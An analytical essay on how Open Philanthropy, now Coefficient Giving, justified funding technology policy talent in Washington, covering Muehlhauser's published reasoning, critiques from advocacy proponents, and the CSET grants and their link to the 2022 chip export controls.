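# Open Philanthropy's Theory of Change for Funding US Technology Policy Talent

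## The foundation, its AI policy programme and the fellowship

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is an American grantmaking organization funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. From 2019 it spent heavily on people and institutions that could advise the US government on artificial intelligence and on biosecurity, the protection of populations against dangerous pathogens, natural or engineered. In 2021 it started its own fellowship, which trained people for policy work and paid for temporary placements in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellowship's organizers then set up a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, to run it. The spending was based on a theory of change, an account of how a funder expects its grants to lead to the outcome it wants. The foundation expected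 its money to bring people with technical knowledge into Washington. Some of them would stay, and years later their presence would improve the government's decisions about technologies that few officials had studied.

### The foundation and its money

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz. It became an independent organization in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, describing its mission as unchanged but with a new emphasis on working with more donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Tuna and Moskovitz have committed to giving away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, and by the time of the announcement the organization had helped them give more than $4 billion. It started dedicated work with other donors in earnest only in 2024,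 so while it was building its presence in Washington it was mainly spending the couple's money.

Coefficient Giving chooses causes before it chooses grants, using three criteria. Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply it affects them. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, and tractability is how much further progress such money could buy. Its example is lead poisoning, which accounts for around a million deaths a year and drew only $10–15 million a year from philanthropy before 2024. There was also evidence that the problem was tractable. After Bangladesh's food safety authority acted against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

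AI was a less clear-cut case because it was less clearly tractable. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety work in 2015, when few other philanthropists were in the field, and it thought the stakes might be enormous. But Berger and Oehlsen concede in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, the foundation's retrospective on the period, that there were not many obvious ways to improve the outcome in those early years.

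The causes also differ in how well results can be measured. A funder can test for lead in blood and, while waiting for those results, in spices and paint. The foundation calls cleaner paint an intermediate goal, meaning one it pursues because reaching it should improve the final outcome. Nobody can similarly measure the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. For such causes, Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness estimates less informative and relies more on prioritising intermediate goals, making qualitative comparisons and ranking possible grants against one another. The Washington grants fall into this category, so any assessment of them, including the foundation's own, depends far more on judgement than an assessment of the lead work does.

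### Luke Muehlhauser

Luke Muehlhauser wrote most of the published reasoning behind the AI policy grants. He had been executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that was among the first organizations to study the dangers of highly advanced AI, and he joined Open Philanthropy as a research analyst in 2015. According to Coefficient Giving's profile of him, he investigated subjects including the social sciences, global catastrophic risks, animal consciousness and forecasting before leading its AI governance grantmaking.

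Muehlhauser no longer runs all of the foundation's AI policy work. In July 2026 the foundation hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank on science and technology policy, to oversee its work on US AI policy. Muehlhauser helped recruit him and renamed his own team, where he is managing director, "AI Governance & International Policy". According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Muehlhauser's team may still make some US grants, but the hope is that Watney will eventually take responsibility for the whole portfolio.

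Muehlhauser also sat on the board of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, a post that later drew criticism. He was one of its four directors in October 2023, as Bordelon reported in Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in the company in 2021. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy told Politico that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. In May 2024, Anthropic announced that he had decided to step down to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, does not include him among the six directors it named in October 2026, when a seventh seat was vacant.

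### The ideas behind the grants

Open Philanthropy placed its AI work in what it called its longtermism-motivated portfolio. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a moral priority. To a longtermist, a pandemic that killed everyone would be worse than one that killed nearly everyone by much more than the difference in deaths, because extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. People who reject this view can still have a reason to fund AI safety. Berger and Oehlsen emphasize a market failure in which companies have comparatively weak commercial incentives to invest in safety and security, even though the consequences for everyone else could be severe.

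The foundation was worried about transformative AI, which Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) defines as software with at least as profound an effect on the world's course as the Industrial Revolution. The definition covers any software with such an effect, whatever its design or level of intelligence. Even a few narrow systems would qualify if the United States and Russia used them to automate key parts of nuclear command and control, and the automation caused an unintended nuclear war. Muehlhauser gave this as only one example and hoped it was very unlikely. In 2016, the foundation estimated that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

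AI governance covers the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how AI systems affect society. Examples include a law requiring companies to hold a licence before building advanced models, and a company's internal policy on the safeguards required before it releases a model with dangerous abilities. Muehlhauser meant to support both research into what good governance would be and practical work to get governments and companies to adopt it.

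Some of that money went to field-building, which means funding the people, institutions and networks of a field rather than a particular result. In March 2020, for instance, Open Philanthropy recommended $593,540 in flexible support for individuals who wanted to study for, or try out, careers in AI policy. The results of such grants are harder to predict than those of commissioning a paper on export controls, and a funder that pays for a student's master's degree may wait a decade to learn what the student does with the training. The foundation preferred this approach because it was unsure which policies would help.

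Open Philanthropy could tolerate the wait, and the many disappointments likely to come with it, because it was committed to hits-based giving, in which a funder accepts that most grants may fail because a few may succeed greatly. If one of twenty equal-sized grants yields benefits worth a hundred times its cost and the other nineteen yield nothing, the twenty together still return five times what they cost.

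Muehlhauser's model of a hit comes from nuclear policy. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on proliferation. Its work included a report by Ash Carter and others on what might happen to the arsenal. Shortly before publication, Carnegie's president arranged for them to present the findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill that Carter had helped to draft. The resulting Nunn-Lugar programme spent hundreds of millions of dollars helping former Soviet states to secure and dismantle weapons, including more than 7,600 warheads by 2013.

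Muehlhauser uses the episode only to show how large an effect technology governance can have, and he allows that his own grants might never match it. It serves that purpose well, but it is little guide to the odds of success, because it was picked in hindsight without counting the foundation-funded task forces that senators ignored. Hits-based giving is also hard to test from outside, because a run of failed grants is to be expected whether the funder's judgement is good or poor.

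### Why AI and biosecurity went together

The fellowship covered AI and biosecurity. Both fields were part of Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks, meaning dangers that could severely harm humanity worldwide, and the foundation filed its spending on the 2022 fellows under both headings. Of those 15 fellows, ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity.

AI and biosecurity also overlap in substance. Berger and Oehlsen consider the design of pathogens more lethal and more transmissible than those found in nature one of the gravest misuses of AI, so biosecurity officials need to know something about AI models, and AI officials need to know something about laboratories. In both fields, government has to make rules for fast-moving technologies whose leading experts mostly work outside government.

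### How outside experts reach Washington

Three kinds of institution served as host organizations, where the fellows worked from day to day. The work differs a good deal between them, and Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, the programme's page for applicants, describes what each involves.

Congress passes laws and oversees the executive branch. A fellow there joins either the personal office of a senator or representative or the staff of a committee. The fellow may research an issue, explain a technology to members, help draft a bill, prepare a hearing or look for allies in other offices. The work is fast-paced and covers a wide range of subjects, so an AI specialist can expect to handle much besides AI.

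Federal agencies, which make up most of the executive branch, make, implement and enforce policy. Fellows in an agency analyse technical questions, write and edit policy documents, brief their superiors and coordinate with other parts of the government. For these posts, the programme looked for fellows with deeper expertise and the patience to manage relations within and between federal offices.

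Think tanks have no legal authority, but their staff try to inform the people who do, through reports, articles, briefings and events. Junior fellows mostly assist on existing projects, while experienced ones may lead research and brief policymakers. The work is less directly involved in decisions than a job in Congress or an agency, and it suits people whose strength is research.

Offices accept outsiders partly because they lack their own technical staff. Bordelon found that supporters and critics of Open Philanthropy's network agreed on this. Remco Zwetsloot, a co-founder of Horizon, told Politico that government offices would ideally have permanent in-house experts, and that he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary.

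Other fellowships had filled part of the gap for years before Open Philanthropy started its own. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society, runs one that sends scientists to federal agencies and to Congress. Joseph Keller, who holds a doctorate in cognitive science, spent his AAAS fellowship at the National Science Foundation, working on funding for basic research in computational neuroscience and advanced computing. Open Philanthropy later chose him for the first class of its own fellowship. TechCongress, a smaller programme, places technologists on Capitol Hill. Its 2022 fellows met several congressional offices before choosing one, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*, and worked on issues including Medicaid data, telecommunications and intellectual property.

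In Congress, the sponsor usually pays the fellow and the office directs the work. AAAS and TechCongress both fund congressional fellows, and according to Bordelon the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill and in the federal government. An office gains a full-time member of staff without paying the salary. It can reject candidates, but the sponsor has already decided who they are and which subjects they know. Open Philanthropy adopted this model and pointed applicants to the AAAS and TechCongress programmes as comparable. Unlike a scientific society, it was a funder with declared concerns about the technologies its fellows would work on.

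### Timeline

- **2015:** Open Philanthropy begins to fund work on AI safety.
- **2019:** The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, opens with Open Philanthropy's money.
- **2020:** Open Philanthropy awards scholarships for careers in AI policy.
- **2021:** Open Philanthropy announces its Technology Policy Fellowship.
- **2022:** The first 15 fellows start work at their host organizations.
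- **2022:** Joan Gass and Remco Zwetsloot found the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

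## The published argument for funding people before policies

Muehlhauser set out most of the reasoning behind these grants in two texts. *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* was the foundation's public account of its priorities in 2020. *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021) gives his own views, for readers already familiar with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others. Neither is laid out as a formal argument, but together they support this reconstruction:

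1. Government decisions could greatly affect how transformative AI turns out.
2. For most of the intermediate goals a funder might pursue, nobody knows whether success would do good or harm.
3. That doubt lowers the expected value of paying for such a goal, often below the foundation's threshold for making a grant.
4. Further research, or simply the course of events, may reveal which goals are good.
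5. Knowledgeable people with standing in government will be useful whichever goals prove right, and they need years to acquire that standing.
6. The foundation should therefore pay for research, for advice to officials, and for people who can act once more is known.

The case for a fellowship depends heavily on the claim that people stay useful whichever goals turn out to be right, which Muehlhauser leaves largely implicit. The claim can be questioned because a capable official can also be effective at pursuing a harmful policy. The best defence is that people can change their minds more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

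In 2020 Open Philanthropy was already funding research and advocacy on a few policy goals it had come to favour, such as better methods for gaining high assurance that an advanced AI system will work as intended. But it had no concrete list of such goals, because its expectations about their long-run effects were still changing.

### Sign uncertainty

Muehlhauser uses the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might increase that risk by giving an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might ease political conflict by speeding up economic growth, or it might leave too little time to develop and test safeguards. A funder facing sign uncertainty could waste money on a campaign that fails, and could also do harm by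 funding one that succeeds.

Muehlhauser works through the difference in a footnote. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 a unit. Now suppose the grant has a 40% chance of achieving nothing, a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, and the same 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = 20 units, at a cost of $50,000 a unit. The second grant is twice as likely to do good as harm, but its expected value is half that of the first. A funder willing to pay up to $40,000 a unit would make the first grant and refuse the second. A funder who practices hits-based giving can therefore accept many grants that do nothing, but far fewer that do harm.

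Muehlhauser does not take the example further, but his figures also show what waiting could be worth. If someone could learn which way the effect would go before acting, and then drop the harmful cases, the expected value would return to 40 units. This is the reason to fund people who can decide later. An even chance that the opportunity closes in the meantime would cancel the gain, because half of 40 is the 20 units the funder could have expected from acting at once. The expected value falls further if those people misread the evidence or have no influence when the time comes. Funding people first therefore makes sense only if they can learn enough before the opportunity closes and have the influence to act on what they learn.

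### Three bottlenecks and a decisive period

By 2021 Muehlhauser was struggling to find enough grants that met the foundation's standard, and he blamed three bottlenecks, one of which was a shortage of longtermists. He used a survey of effective altruists and an estimate of the movement's size to put the number of longtermists worldwide at a few thousand, compared with about 3.3 million vegetarians in the United States alone. Even fewer had the skills and interest to work on AI governance, so most of his grants supported people who, as far as he knew, did not share the foundation's outlook.

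This would have been less of an obstacle if the foundation had known which goals to pay those people to pursue, but it lacked what Muehlhauser calls strategic clarity. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with others who had worked on the subject for years, and they agreed on very little. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower progress in AI would make an existential catastrophe less likely. He suspected there was less agreement than a few years before, perhaps partly because more people had joined the discussion.

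The obvious remedy was to commission research into which goals were worth pursuing, but this research was hard to delegate. Muehlhauser found it hard to define useful projects for researchers who did not have the long-run future in mind, because they often approach questions differently from those who do. In a minority of cases, the research also risked producing hazardous information.

He advised longtermists to prepare by choosing jobs partly for what they would learn and by building credibility through many years of dedicated service. Once the right policies became clearer, they might be senior enough to help put them into effect. In the meantime, working in government would teach them what pressures officials face, which would help them judge policies. He suggested the foundation's fellowship as one way to start.

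He also thought that the decisions with the most effect on how transformative AI turns out might fall within a period of one to 20 years. If this "AI crunch time" came before 2100, he guessed that it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to 15 years, though he gave no argument for these dates. Many of the key decisions would fall to technology and national security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, to the leading AI companies, and perhaps to a few semiconductor firms. He warned that many of the most important decisions might come before the period began.

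The advice depends on which date in this range is right. Someone who entered government in 2022 would have had three years to prepare for a period beginning in 2025, and 38 years for one beginning in 2060. Experienced people have an advantage if the period begins early, while a later start leaves time to train undergraduates.

The plan also depended on eventually gaining strategic clarity. Muehlhauser said that several people, including him, had spent years looking for it, but he was not sure they had made much progress. He also hoped that events would narrow the possibilities. That is plausible, but events that make a problem clear may also leave less time to deal with it.

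Muehlhauser thought strategic clarity had been harder to reach in AI governance than in biosecurity, which weakens the argument for the biosecurity half of the fellowship. A funder with a better idea of which biosecurity measures would help has less need to fund people as a way to keep options open, because it can fund work on those measures directly. Placing biologists in government may still make sense, especially if officials lack the expertise to carry out measures that specialists already support, but that argument needs evidence of a skills shortage.

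### The historical evidence

Muehlhauser uses the Nunn-Lugar programme as an example of how much technology governance can achieve. The programme also fits the argument for funding people before policies, though he does not stress this, because Ash Carter, an outside expert, needed people in the senators' offices who could turn a proposal into a bill. According to Muehlhauser's footnotes, three congressional staff members stayed behind after Carter's meeting with the senators and drafted the legislation with him.

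The same footnotes make it harder to tell what the foundations' money achieved. Nunn recalled that Carter's report had an "astounding effect" and that the senators built a consensus within three or four weeks. But Carter and his co-author William Perry later wrote that Nunn, Lugar and their staff were already working on a similar scheme. The report may have improved or hastened a bill that would have come anyway. Muehlhauser also notes that his comparison with AI does not mean that its risks resemble those of loose nuclear weapons, or that aggressive arms control for AI should be an urgent priority.

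He had looked at a broader set of precedents in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017). He chose the cases mainly because they seemed similar to the young field of AI risk as he saw it in mid-2016, and because useful histories were available. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the others more quickly. His main finding was that the obvious ways to build a field, such as fellowships, conferences, professorships and research centres, often work.

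Bioethics is the closest precedent for the foundation's plan. From the 1960s, new techniques such as heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly neglected. Philosophers and theologians took them up, with money from the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations, among others. When government commissions and courts turned to the subject in the 1970s and 1980s, a group of specialists was ready to advise them. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% required one in medical ethics or bioethics. Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists and other early funders spent between $10 million and $20 million helping to bring about this change.

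Muehlhauser thinks those funders also "got lucky", because the American Medical Association had largely given up making authoritative statements on ethics. In Europe, the medical societies kept their authority and bioethicists remained secondary. His impression is that the American field would have grown much more slowly without philanthropy, but he cannot be sure. Field-building succeeded in bioethics, though there is still no agreement that the change was for the better.

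The conservative legal movement in the United States is a closer parallel to a fellowship. Henry Manne, a legal scholar and fundraiser, ran a programme that supported economists while they took law degrees, and 16 of its 33 fellows went on to academic posts. He also organized economics seminars for judges, which 40% of federal judges had attended by 1990. These figures are impressive, but they don't measure how many rulings came out differently, and placement counts in any talent programme have the same limitation.

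Neoliberalism, the movement for freer markets associated with Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman, also fits the theory in part. Hayek persuaded supporters to spend decades cultivating academics and other intellectuals, and their ideas were ready when the economic orthodoxy faltered in the 1970s. But Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason for the movement's success may have been that its policies benefited large companies and rich individuals, who could pay to promote them. AI safety has had some very rich donors, but its proposals would often impose costs on companies. Berger and Oehlsen report that AI's growing economic importance has produced a well-funded opposition to many safety efforts.

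Muehlhauser did include two fields that had barely grown, cryonics (preserving bodies at low temperature in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology. Advocates of both sought popular attention before they had done much scientific work. They also disparaged established scientists in neighbouring fields, who then worked to exclude them. As Muehlhauser allows, the simplest explanation for the slow growth is that the technologies may not be feasible, so the two cases are limited evidence for favouring quiet credibility over publicity.

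Cases like these can show that a modest sum spent early has sometimes preceded a large change in law or professional practice, and how that might have happened. Like the Nunn-Lugar episode, they are little help in estimating how likely such changes are, so Muehlhauser's sample doesn't support the word "often" in his main finding. Adding two failures helps a little, but he chose those as well.

### From uncertainty to shortage

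By April 2023 Muehlhauser was less uncertain about policy. "Much has changed", he wrote in *12 tentative ideas for US AI policy*, which lists goals he thought would improve the odds of a good outcome. He still called the ideas tentative and his own, but he now considered ambitious regulation warranted because half of AI experts saw a reasonable chance of extremely bad results, such as human extinction.

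This should have weakened the case for funding people first, which rested on not knowing which policies were right, but the foundation kept funding people and gave a different reason. In 2025, Berger and Oehlsen divided its AI work into three strands: "visibility" into what AI systems can do, "safeguards" against the worst outcomes, and "capacity", meaning the people and organizations needed for the other two. The safeguards they considered valuable included proposals to make large developers adopt safety practices, such as California's SB 53 and a bipartisan bill in Congress. Capacity included fellowships that place early-career people in nonprofits, government offices and AI companies.

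The argument for the capacity strand is that AI safety has too few people. Climate science has tens of thousands of researchers and nuclear safety has decades of institutional knowledge, while AI safety has neither and must build new fields "on a deadline". On this view, a funder needs people even when it knows what it wants, because someone has to draft the rules and test the models. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* similarly attributes the early emphasis on talent pipelines and new research centres to the small size of the field. This argument is compatible with the one from uncertainty, but it favours specialists who can start work at once over generalists who can adapt.

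Muehlhauser has since offered a further defence, again as a personal view. He credits most concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people who worked for years, largely behind the scenes. His examples include government AI safety institutes, export controls on chips and AI companies' safety policies. He also thinks the greatest barrier to action is a lack of political will, and wants people who expect catastrophe to argue their case loudly. The examples are real achievements, but he is judging a kind of work he has funded for years, and he does not show how much of the progress depended on it.

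The foundation has better evidence that its programmes influence careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by a member of its capacity-building team, describes a 2023 survey of 329 people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Without prompting, 60% named a programme or organization that the team was funding among the four most important influences on their careers. University groups were named most often, by 25%. The survey left out people whom the same programmes had failed to influence, and it relied on respondents' own accounts of why they had chosen their work. It also did not measure whether their careers had improved any policy. The author acknowledges having no rigorous way to compare the value of recruiting people with that of doing the work directly.

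When Coefficient Giving announced his appointment in July 2026, Caleb Watney made a version of the argument that gives policies and people equal weight. He said philanthropy should have carefully checked proposals ready for use and should help put thoughtful people in positions to evaluate those proposals.

### The case for advocacy

Jason Green-Lowe, who led the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, thinks this preparation has gone on too long. In *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), the overview of a series of essays, he estimates that the field has three researchers for every advocate and argues that the ratio should be reversed. The main problem, in his view, is that AI companies profit from releasing products early while others bear much of the risk. He thinks people understand that problem well enough and that solving it takes political effort.

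In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), Green-Lowe responds to Muehlhauser by name, arguing that radical uncertainty is reasonable only at the very beginning of a field. Green-Lowe contends that by 2025 researchers knew enough about how AI systems can pursue unintended goals to justify some basic rules, such as requiring a company to get a second opinion from an auditor, insurer or regulator before it deploys a billion-dollar model. Green-Lowe adds that anyone who still doubts such rules would help should name a specific cost that might outweigh the benefit.

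Green-Lowe estimates that even strict regulation would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government about $60 million. He weighs this against a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, which is worth $1 trillion at $1 million a life. The calculation omits the possibility that regulation increases the risk of catastrophe, which Muehlhauser raises in a footnote. Green-Lowe considers several ways regulation might backfire, including companies moving abroad and monopolies growing, and finds them all unlikely or minor. The two therefore disagree mostly about how much expected harm to count against regulation. Green-Lowe has a good case for audits and whistleblower protection, because it is hard to see how a modest rule in these areas could cause a disaster. His case is weaker for measures that would substantially slow American companies while foreign competitors carried on.

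Readers challenged Green-Lowe on two of these dangers. One argued that advocates, by working mainly with the Biden administration, had created Republican opposition to a subject that had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe agreed that relying on one party was careless, but thought the opposition was weak and advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties. Another reader accepted that AI companies would stay in the United States but expected investment to move to countries with lighter rules. Green-Lowe was willing to give up a little American influence for a lower risk of catastrophe. A third reader, thinking of technical research, objected that both research and advocacy should be funded because few people are suited to both. The reader withdrew the objection on learning that Green-Lowe meant research on governance.

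Green-Lowe had an interest in the outcome, since his organization needed money and he wrote the opening post of the series partly to raise it. He is less hostile to talent programmes than his title suggests. He credits technology fellowships with placing people where their scientific expertise is useful, and complains that nobody is training enough people to persuade politicians. His plan would also need some of the same people. After Congress passes a law, he expects the responsible agency to spend several months hiring staff and several more drafting regulations. A supply of trained candidates would shorten the hiring.

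Money for political campaigning has since grown. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in October that political action committees favouring AI safety had become major funders in the midterm elections. Their main opponent, which had started with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives, reported no new donations in the previous quarter. Green-Lowe's ratio of researchers to advocates predates that campaign, so it is a poor guide to where additional funding should go.

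### The pace of AI in 2026

His point about time has become harder to dismiss. He estimated that even a bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support from both parties would not have produced working regulations until October 2027. If advocates first had to spend three years building a movement, the rules would not start to change companies' behaviour until about 2030.

The foundation now plans for the possibility that this is too late. In September 2026 the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that transformative AI might arrive within the next few years. The foundation expected to commit more than $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and field-building, up from $351 million in 2025, and had already committed over $150 million to biosecurity. One team works on what to do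 if transformative AI comes soon, while the others plan for both early and late arrival. The foundation also makes grants faster. It approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation.

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), the leader of one of the foundation's AI teams writes that shorter timelines have led staff to spend more effort identifying gaps and finding founders for new organizations to fill them. This approach suits people who can already run an organization, but it does not entirely replace junior recruitment. The team leader also says that recent graduates have done well as grantmakers.

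A slow pipeline still makes sense as a hedge. If the decisive period began in 2025 and lasts 15 years, someone who enters government now could be senior for much of it. If transformative AI arrives by 2029, the pipeline's main benefit will have come from the people it recruited early, and funders would achieve more in Washington by moving experienced specialists into posts where they can act immediately. On Green-Lowe's optimistic timetable, if someone took a first job in Congress in January 2027 and found a popular bill ready to introduce, its rules would take effect in mid-2029.

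## What the grants to CSET and other institutions show

Two years before it announced the fellowship, Open Philanthropy made a much larger attempt to bring technical knowledge to Washington. In January 2019 it recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch CSET, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. CSET is the most useful case for checking the theory against what happened, because several of its early staff soon went to work at the White House and journalists have since pieced together the history of a major policy they worked on there.

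### The case for the grant

Open Philanthropy expected officials to face growing demands for action if AI research kept advancing quickly, and it wanted them to have good advice when those demands came. It already agreed with the report *Technology Roulette* that people in national security and foreign policy often focus too much on technological superiority. A country with the best AI can still have an accident with its own systems, or enter an arms race in which each side fears losing its weapons unless it strikes first. The foundation thought a single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such dangers much worse, and it hoped better-informed officials would take them seriously.

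CSET planned to assess technology in countries of interest to US policymakers and to write briefings with practical options. It also aimed to prepare its staff, students, faculty and affiliates for key policy roles, so it was a talent programme as well as a research centre.

Open Philanthropy's case for funding CSET rested largely on its founding director, Jason Matheny. He had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research organization of the US intelligence agencies, and he sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. He had also worked in global health, and Open Philanthropy believed he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible at a given cost. Open Philanthropy would need to reconsider its support if he left.

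The foundation was also concerned that useful advice might not yet be possible because AI's risks were so poorly understood, and that CSET might bring on premature regulation by drawing attention to the subject. By 2023, Muehlhauser, who investigated the grant, favoured ambitious regulation. Hastening regulation, which counted against the grant when he recommended it, might therefore have counted in its favour before the grant's five years were over.

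### Matheny's departure and the 2021 renewal

Matheny soon left CSET. He led White House policy on technology and national security, and in July 2022 he became president of RAND, a large nonprofit research organization, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), a document filed for a congressional hearing. By August 2021 Dewey Murdick, previously CSET's director of data science, had replaced him, and the foundation still increased its funding that month.

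CSET announced an increase of $42 million, but Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists a grant of $38.92 million over three years. The difference is probably a separate $3.33 million biosecurity grant from Open Philanthropy for a project on dual-use research, meaning biological research that people could also use to cause harm. The two grants add up to $42.25 million. With the original $55 million, they come to $97.25 million, so CSET's reported total of more than $100 million must include other money, perhaps Open Philanthropy's January 2021 support and grants from smaller donors.

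Murdick told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the new one validated CSET's work. By then the centre had produced more than 120 reports, with help from over 70 student research assistants. But in its notice of the main 2021 grant, which is only a few sentences long, the foundation did not assess what the first $55 million had achieved. The renewal probably means that the foundation was satisfied, but it is weak evidence that policy had improved.

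The foundation also kept funding Matheny. In spring 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risks and $10 million for biosecurity, both for him to spend at his discretion, as *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported. It added $2.5 million on the same terms in 2025. His departure from CSET removed one of the main reasons for the original grant, but it gave the foundation a trusted contact in the White House and then a second institution to fund.

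### From CSET into government

In its August 2021 announcement, CSET reported that former staff were working at the National Security Council, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and Congress, and that some current staff were serving as fellows in government. CSET gave no numbers, but institutional biographies record the careers of a few individuals.

Saif Khan's career fits the theory well. Before joining CSET, he had spent a decade as an intellectual property lawyer and held a master's degree in physics. At CSET he studied AI policy and semiconductor supply chains, according to CSET's page *Saif Khan*. He then became a director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, according to his biography at ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory. The Institute for Progress (IFP), where he is now a fellow, lists two more government posts: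 adviser to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party and principal adviser on AI policy to the Secretary of Commerce.

Emily Weinstein researched technology transfer and China's science and technology system at CSET before becoming its "Commerce Department Fellow", according to CSET's *Emily S. Weinstein*. That job title suggests that CSET placed her in the department while she stayed affiliated with the centre, an arrangement much like the foundation's own fellowship.

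These careers show that CSET staff reached relevant offices, but the grant probably mattered more for some than for others. Matheny had already run a federal research agency, so he would have been a credible candidate for a senior White House post without CSET. Khan is a better example of the grant's possible effect, because he came from private legal practice and CSET paid him to develop the expertise he later used in government, though another think tank might have hired him.

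### The semiconductor controls

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration blocked American chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their most powerful AI chips to China. It also restricted the tools that Chinese companies would need to make such chips themselves. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the new rules a landmark in US-China relations.

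The fullest account of CSET's part in this is WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, published in August 2025 and based on interviews with more than ten former officials and policy experts. Matheny, Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra all worked at CSET before working on AI policy in the Biden White House. In February 2020, Chhabra co-wrote a report urging the United States and its allies to coordinate their terms for exporting advanced AI chips to China. Two months later, Khan co-wrote a paper arguing for controls on chipmaking equipment. That August, Buchanan warned that the United States was running out of time to restrict China's access to computing power.

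The link is closer for the equipment than for the chips. Khan wanted to keep China "reliant on democracies for state-of-the-art chips", which meant Chinese companies could keep buying them. One former official recalled that work on the equipment began as early as the presidential transition. During 2021 some officials decided that dependence on American suppliers was no longer enough and sought to cut off the chips as well. The final policy therefore went further than Khan's proposal, though it was consistent with Buchanan's broader concern about computing power.

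Former officials credited Chhabra's skill and determination with getting the policy through the bureaucracy. Their account is the best evidence that it mattered who was in office, because the White House needed the agreement of several cabinet secretaries and the Commerce Department wanted narrower restrictions.

The Biden administration's export controls had other causes too. The first Trump administration had restricted the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC, and had worked with the Netherlands to limit exports of the most advanced chipmaking equipment. In 2020 it extended a rule on foreign goods made with American technology to cover Huawei, and the Biden administration later used the same rule for its own controls. The commission Matheny sat on had also recommended coordinated controls on equipment. Some officials were thinking about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI superior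 to humans in every intellectual field. Others worried about cyberattacks, bioweapons, or a Chinese supercomputer reportedly used to develop hypersonic missiles, and the last of these concerns had little to do with AI.

The evidence shows that CSET paid people to develop proposals and that some of them later held posts where they could put similar proposals into effect. This one case cannot show whether the government would have adopted the controls without them, or how much later it would have done so, because no one can observe what the Biden administration would have done without CSET's alumni.

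It is also unclear whether the controls made the world safer. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible", which is close to the pursuit of superiority that worried Open Philanthropy in 2019. A larger lead might give American companies more time for safety work, or it might intensify the race and make cooperation with China harder. Muehlhauser counts export controls on chips among the field's achievements, but the foundation's original argument for CSET is also a reason to doubt that they belong there. The policy may not last either. In 2025 President Trump restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then agreed later that year to license them.

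### A think tank with one main donor

Critics of this kind of funding worry that a think tank reliant on one donor will come to share the donor's concerns. This can happen without the donor dictating any conclusions, because the donor can choose whom to fund at the start and researchers know who will decide on the next grant. Politico described CSET in 2023 as funded "almost entirely" by Open Philanthropy, whose main 2021 grant averaged about $13 million a year. CSET's other grants have been much smaller. The Hewlett Foundation awarded $275,000 for 12 months in October 2024 (*Georgetown University*), and CSET announced $500,000 from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation for work on AI and cybersecurity.

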